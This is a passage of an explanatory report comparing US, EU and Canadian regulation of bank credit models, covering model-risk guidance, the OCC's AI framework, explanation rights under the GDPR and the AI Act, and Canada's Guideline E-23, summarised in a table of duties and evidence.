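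Supervision has changed more quickly than the law. OCC (2025) announced that its examiners would no longer ask for, review or follow up on a bank's disparate-impact analysis. They still look for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. They also analyse mortgage data for signs of it. For most other loans, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex. That leaves few people outside the bank who could notice a gap in approval rates.

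### Supervision of a bank's models

Bank supervisors are separately concerned that a bank can lose a lot of money by trusting a bad loan model. From 2011, examiners used guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or that people misuse. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

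Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the new guidance keeps three parts of validation: checking whether the model's design makes sense, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it in use. A readable model helps most with checking the design. The guidance drops much of the old detail, such as how to check a model's code or study cases in which staff overrode it. It also puts less weight on validators being organisationally separate from the model's developers.

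The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. A model must now be "complex" and apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The several hundred trees clearly qualify as a model. It is less clear whether the two-line formula does, because a clerk can calculate it on paper but the bank used statistics to find its weights. If a bank can treat a readable formula as too simple to count, it has a small incentive to use one, but the formula no longer gets the scrutiny that might find its mistakes.

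The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Orrick notes that the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. So an examiner can't object merely because a bank skipped a validation step, but could object if the missing step led to reckless lending.

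The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers the bank's loan model but not the language model that summarises applications. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. A commentary in American Banker agreed that the 2011 guidance fitted language models badly, but criticised the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it, since examiners would still ask how banks control these systems. The agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to further guidance.

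The new guidance may suit experienced banks, but it gives others less help just as they may need more. FinRegLab (2026), a credit research organisation, expects machine learning to predict default better but also to require new approaches to governance, compliance and validation.

US security duties are older and more firmly binding. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 and the standards that implement it, a bank must have a security programme to protect customer information, assess risks and test its controls. A separate rule requires it to tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. These duties weren't written for machine learning. Extracting past borrowers' records from a model clearly threatens customer information, but copying only the loan formula may not. In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew a 2022 circular on lenders and other firms that fail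 to protect sensitive consumer data, but the underlying statutes remain.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the agency's new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary uses, but the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest. At the bank, it therefore applies mainly to the summariser and any agent that can act on its output.

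The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including separate ones for privacy, compliance and cybersecurity, but none for explainability, interpretability or fairness between groups. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes explainability as one of several factors a bank may consider when it classifies the risk of a use, along with whether the decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data is. Under compliance, the OCC also warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

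The OCC treats poor explainability as a source of risk but doesn't ask for any particular kind of explanation. It also judges risk more by the consequences of a failure than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts, so an interpretable system can end up in a higher risk tier than a black box.

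Cybersecurity gets more specific treatment. The OCC suggests that banks count an agent's permissions and tool access as part of what an attacker can exploit. This is consistent with research on prompt injection, which favours limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

The framework creates no enforceable requirements, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible".

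The framework does state that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, so the duty to give specific reasons still applies. LeFlore's criticism is stronger as a complaint about enforcement. The framework says that opacity can make outcomes hard to explain, but it gives examiners no test for whether the reasons in a bank's letters are accurate. Better Markets has separately called for independent audits of lending models, which could provide such a test. It also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, but ECOA already requires most of this.

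Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, objected that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The governance component does mention them, but according to Morrison Foerster it only suggests that they "may" identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities. Basil also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and he seems to be right. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a bank is willing to take), yet the governance component suggests that the board may set one.

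NCLC (2026) argued more broadly, in August comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, that AI does not change the need for strong consumer protection laws. The OCC would presumably agree, but the dispute is over who checks whether banks obey those laws.

### What an explanation must contain in the EU

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the EU's most detailed answer to what counts as an explanation. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer had asked how Dun & Bradstreet reached its assessment.

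The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must help the person contest the decision.

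A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use it. The bank therefore can't meet the duty just by publishing its model, even if specialists can read it easily. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. A letter telling the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had missed no payments goes some way toward meeting the European standard, while a US notice could just list "missed payments".

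The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if releasing it would endanger a business secret, because the rule settled the conflict between access and secrecy in advance for every case. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This process could let the bank keep its exact weights from an applicant, but the bank couldn't refuse all explanation merely by calling the model confidential.

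The European right is narrower than the US one in some respects. US lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a program made the decision. The European right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The person also has to ask for the information. A newer directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to a clear explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness.

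### Separate duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the goals in different articles. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The main duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. A bank that builds its own loan model is both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

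Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to prevent or reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. As adopted in 2024, the article lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This partly addresses the problem that a bank can't measure a gap in approval rates between groups without group data. But the article sets no limit on that gap, so a bank could document its data carefully, find no fault in it, and still approve one group far more often than another.

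Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. This information goes to the bank that uses the system, not to the loan applicant.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists several attacks that security researchers study, including data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must take measures against them where appropriate. For credit scoring, the provider generally assesses its own compliance, so the evidence consists mainly of its own tests and documentation.

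Article 86 gives people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for many loan decisions the GDPR or the consumer credit directive may apply instead.

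The duties in Articles 10, 13 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for credit-scoring systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 appears to keep its original date of 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter, which the Commission's proposal did not postpone. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed chapter, so a bank would probably dispute a refused applicant's right to invoke the article before December 2027.

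### Canada's guideline on model risk

Canada takes a third approach by covering AI within the ordinary supervision of models. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. Unlike the US agencies, the office explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, so a bank's loan formula, decision trees and language model can all come under the same guideline.

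Under the guideline, an institution should keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each, and control them from design to retirement. Higher-risk models need closer review and monitoring. The institution should consider explainability and bias, among other matters, but the guideline does not prescribe a method of explanation or a measure of fairness. This flexibility allows it to cover new technology, but two banks could follow it conscientiously and reach different conclusions about how much explanation a loan model needs.

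### Duties and evidence

| Instrument | Goal | Duty | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B, refusal notices | Explanation | Give the specific principal reasons for a refusal | A notice whose reasons match the factors actually used |
| ECOA and Regulation B, discrimination | Fairness | Do not discriminate intentionally, including through proxies | Proof of different treatment or intent; an unequal effect is no longer enough under the regulation |
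| Fair Housing Act and some state laws | Fairness | Justify practices with an unequal effect | Outcomes by group, business need and possible alternatives |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and its standards | Security | Protect customer information | A security programme, risk assessments and tested controls |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Sound models | Validate and monitor models; not enforceable | Checks of design and outcomes, scaled to the risk |
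| OCC framework, November 2026 | Mainly security and compliance | Considerations for examiners; not enforceable | None prescribed |
| GDPR, as interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case | Explanation | Explain the procedure and principles behind an automated decision | An intelligible account for the person; alleged secrets go to an authority or court |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Fairness | Examine data for bias and reduce it | Documentation of data and of measures taken |
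| AI Act, Article 13 | Explanation and interpretability | Let deployers interpret and properly use the output | Instructions on accuracy, limitations and risks |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Security | Protect the system against errors and attacks | Tests and technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Explain the system's role in a significant adverse decision | A clear explanation on request |
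| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Sound models, including AI | Manage each model's risk throughout its life | An inventory, risk ratings, reviews and monitoring |

None of these instruments requires an interpretable model. Article 13 comes closest, but a provider can argue that a black box satisfies it if good instructions and post-hoc explanations let the bank interpret the output. The duty to give accurate reasons puts some indirect pressure on US lenders to use interpretable models, because they can prove a reason is true much more easily when they can read it from the formula. The withdrawn 2022 circular made that pressure explicit. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well would go considerably further than any of these instruments.
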